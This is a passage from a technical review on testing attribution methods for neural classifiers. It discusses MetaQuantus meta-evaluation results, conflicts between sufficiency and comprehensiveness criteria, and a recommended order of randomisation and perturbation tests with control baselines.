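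To judge agreement with the weight check, the tester measures the correlation between two methods' attributions on the trained network and again on the one with random weights. If the correlation is 0.7 both times, the methods probably agree because of the input or their shared mathematics. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the agreement depends on something the network learned, although both methods could still be wrong about what that is.

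### Evaluating the evaluation measures

The measures also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked lowest by another. Löffler and colleagues found almost no correlation between their six measures and concluded that each captures a separate quality. Noise in the measures could also explain the lack of correlation, so this conclusion requires evidence that the measures are reliable.

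Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built MetaQuantus to test measures of attribution quality. They argue that testers who don't know the correct attribution can't check whether a measure is correct, but can still check how it behaves. A good measure's score should hardly change when the tester adds slight noise to the input or the model's weights, and should get clearly worse when the noise is strong enough to change the predicted class.

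They tested ten measures on image classifiers. These are results for photographs, where each measure compared three attribution methods. Pixel-flipping is the image version of perturbation analysis, and faithfulness correlation compares attribution scores with the effect of overwriting random sets of pixels. The two values in each cell come from perturbing the input and perturbing the weights, with the lower one first:

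| Measure | Attribution methods keep their rank under slight noise | Score gets worse under severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.02, 0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.43, 0.50 |

If three methods are ranked at random, each keeps its rank a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation did no better, so its ranking of the methods for a single photograph was essentially arbitrary. Averaging over many photographs may still give a consistent order.

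The two stability measures gave very consistent rankings, but neither rated the attributions worse in more than half of the cases after severe noise. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity rated them worse only 2% of the time. Its scores changed significantly in that test, so they mostly improved, which means the attributions looked more stable after a disruption that changed the prediction. This is direct evidence, though from images rather than time series, that attributions can get good stability scores even when the classifier doesn't work or the input is meaningless.

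Hedström and colleagues nevertheless rank stability measures among the most reliable, because they average four results into one score. In the test with the 2% value, max-sensitivity's four results are 0.45, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.02, which average 0.60. The formula also partly explains their conclusion that no measure is optimal. One of the four results is the average p-value of a test that compares scores before and after slight noise. If the noise makes no systematic difference, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, but the formula treats 1 as perfect. In the table for photographs, 15 of the 20 values lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

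Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid, since it may consistently measure the wrong thing. They list time series among the data they still plan to test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) address validity in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They show that each of three common faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order to another of the three. The criteria are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only a selected set of inputs is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when that set is removed.

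Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose, for example, that a classifier adds 0.6 to the probability of "abnormal" if a recording contains at least one of two knocks, and 0.3 if it contains a hum. A recording with both knocks and the hum gets 0.9.

| Explanation | Output with only this kept | Fall in output when this is removed |
|---|---|---|
| First knock | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hum | 0.3 | 0.3 |

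The knock does better on sufficiency and the hum does better on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are exact, so a more reliable measure wouldn't settle whether to prefer the knock or the hum. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithful" leaves such choices open and that the tester has to justify them by the explanation's purpose. A mechanic should prefer sufficiency when looking for enough evidence to justify the verdict, and comprehensiveness when looking for the single repair that would lower the probability.

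### An order of testing

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies asks for random seeds and the variation between runs, the result of a randomisation check, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Löffler and colleagues add a random baseline, and Baer and colleagues add several replacement values and results for each class. Together these recommendations give the following order, which starts with the cheapest test:

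| Test | Outcome | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the method on the unchanged recording with different seeds | Scores vary | Smaller differences in later tests mean nothing; the method needs more samples |
| | Scores agree | The result is repeatable, which says nothing about the classifier |
| 2. Add small perturbations that keep the class and its probability nearly fixed | Scores move more than between repeats | The method or the network is erratic near this recording |
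| | Scores hardly move | The attribution is stable for this kind and size of change |
| 3. Randomise the weights | Scores hardly change | The attribution mostly reflects the input or the network's design, and is poor evidence about what the network learned |
| | Similarity falls to chance | The scores depend on the weights, or are random |
| 4. Overwrite the top-ranked and lowest-ranked points, with several replacement values and separate results for each class | The method beats the controls in every class with most values | The ranking identifies points that affect this network's output under these replacements |
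| | It beats them in one class or with one value | The conclusion holds only there, and the value may favour a class |
| | It never beats them | The ranking may be poor, but redundant evidence or unsuitable replacement values could also be responsible |

Löffler and colleagues put faithfulness and sanity before robustness because the stability of a meaningless attribution does not matter. It is still practical to run the repeats and small perturbations first, since the tester needs the variation between repeats to interpret all the other results. But the tester should not accept or reject a method on stability before seeing the results of the third and fourth tests.

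The controls should go through all four tests with the real methods:

| Test | New random scores each time | Constant scores | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | fails | passes | passes |
| Small perturbations | fails | passes | passes |
| Random weights | passes | fails | fails |
| Overwriting with zeros | about zero on average | depends on the dataset | often positive |

Random scores need a new seed for each attribution. With a fixed seed, the software returns the same scores for every recording, so the control is constant instead of random.

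The best constant control is the method's own average attribution over the training recordings. When heartbeat recordings all start at the same point in the cardiac cycle, the decisive wave is in about the same place in each one, so this average may score well in perturbation analysis. If a method can't score higher than its own average, its attributions for individual patients add nothing that the test can detect. The control is much weaker on FordA, where the recordings start at different points in the engine's cycle.

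A method can pass all four tests when compared only with random scores, yet produce scores that have nothing to do with how the network uses the recording. Suppose a method multiplies each point's distance from zero by an arbitrary positive number computed from the network's weights. Its scores are repeatable and stable, and they change when the weights do. Large peaks still tend to rank high, so its degradation score will probably be positive when points are replaced with zeros. Plain distance from zero would probably match or beat this method in the fourth test, which is why that test should include the peak-tracing control. A replacement value far from zero would also help, because replacing a large peak would then no longer always change the recording more than replacing a point near zero.
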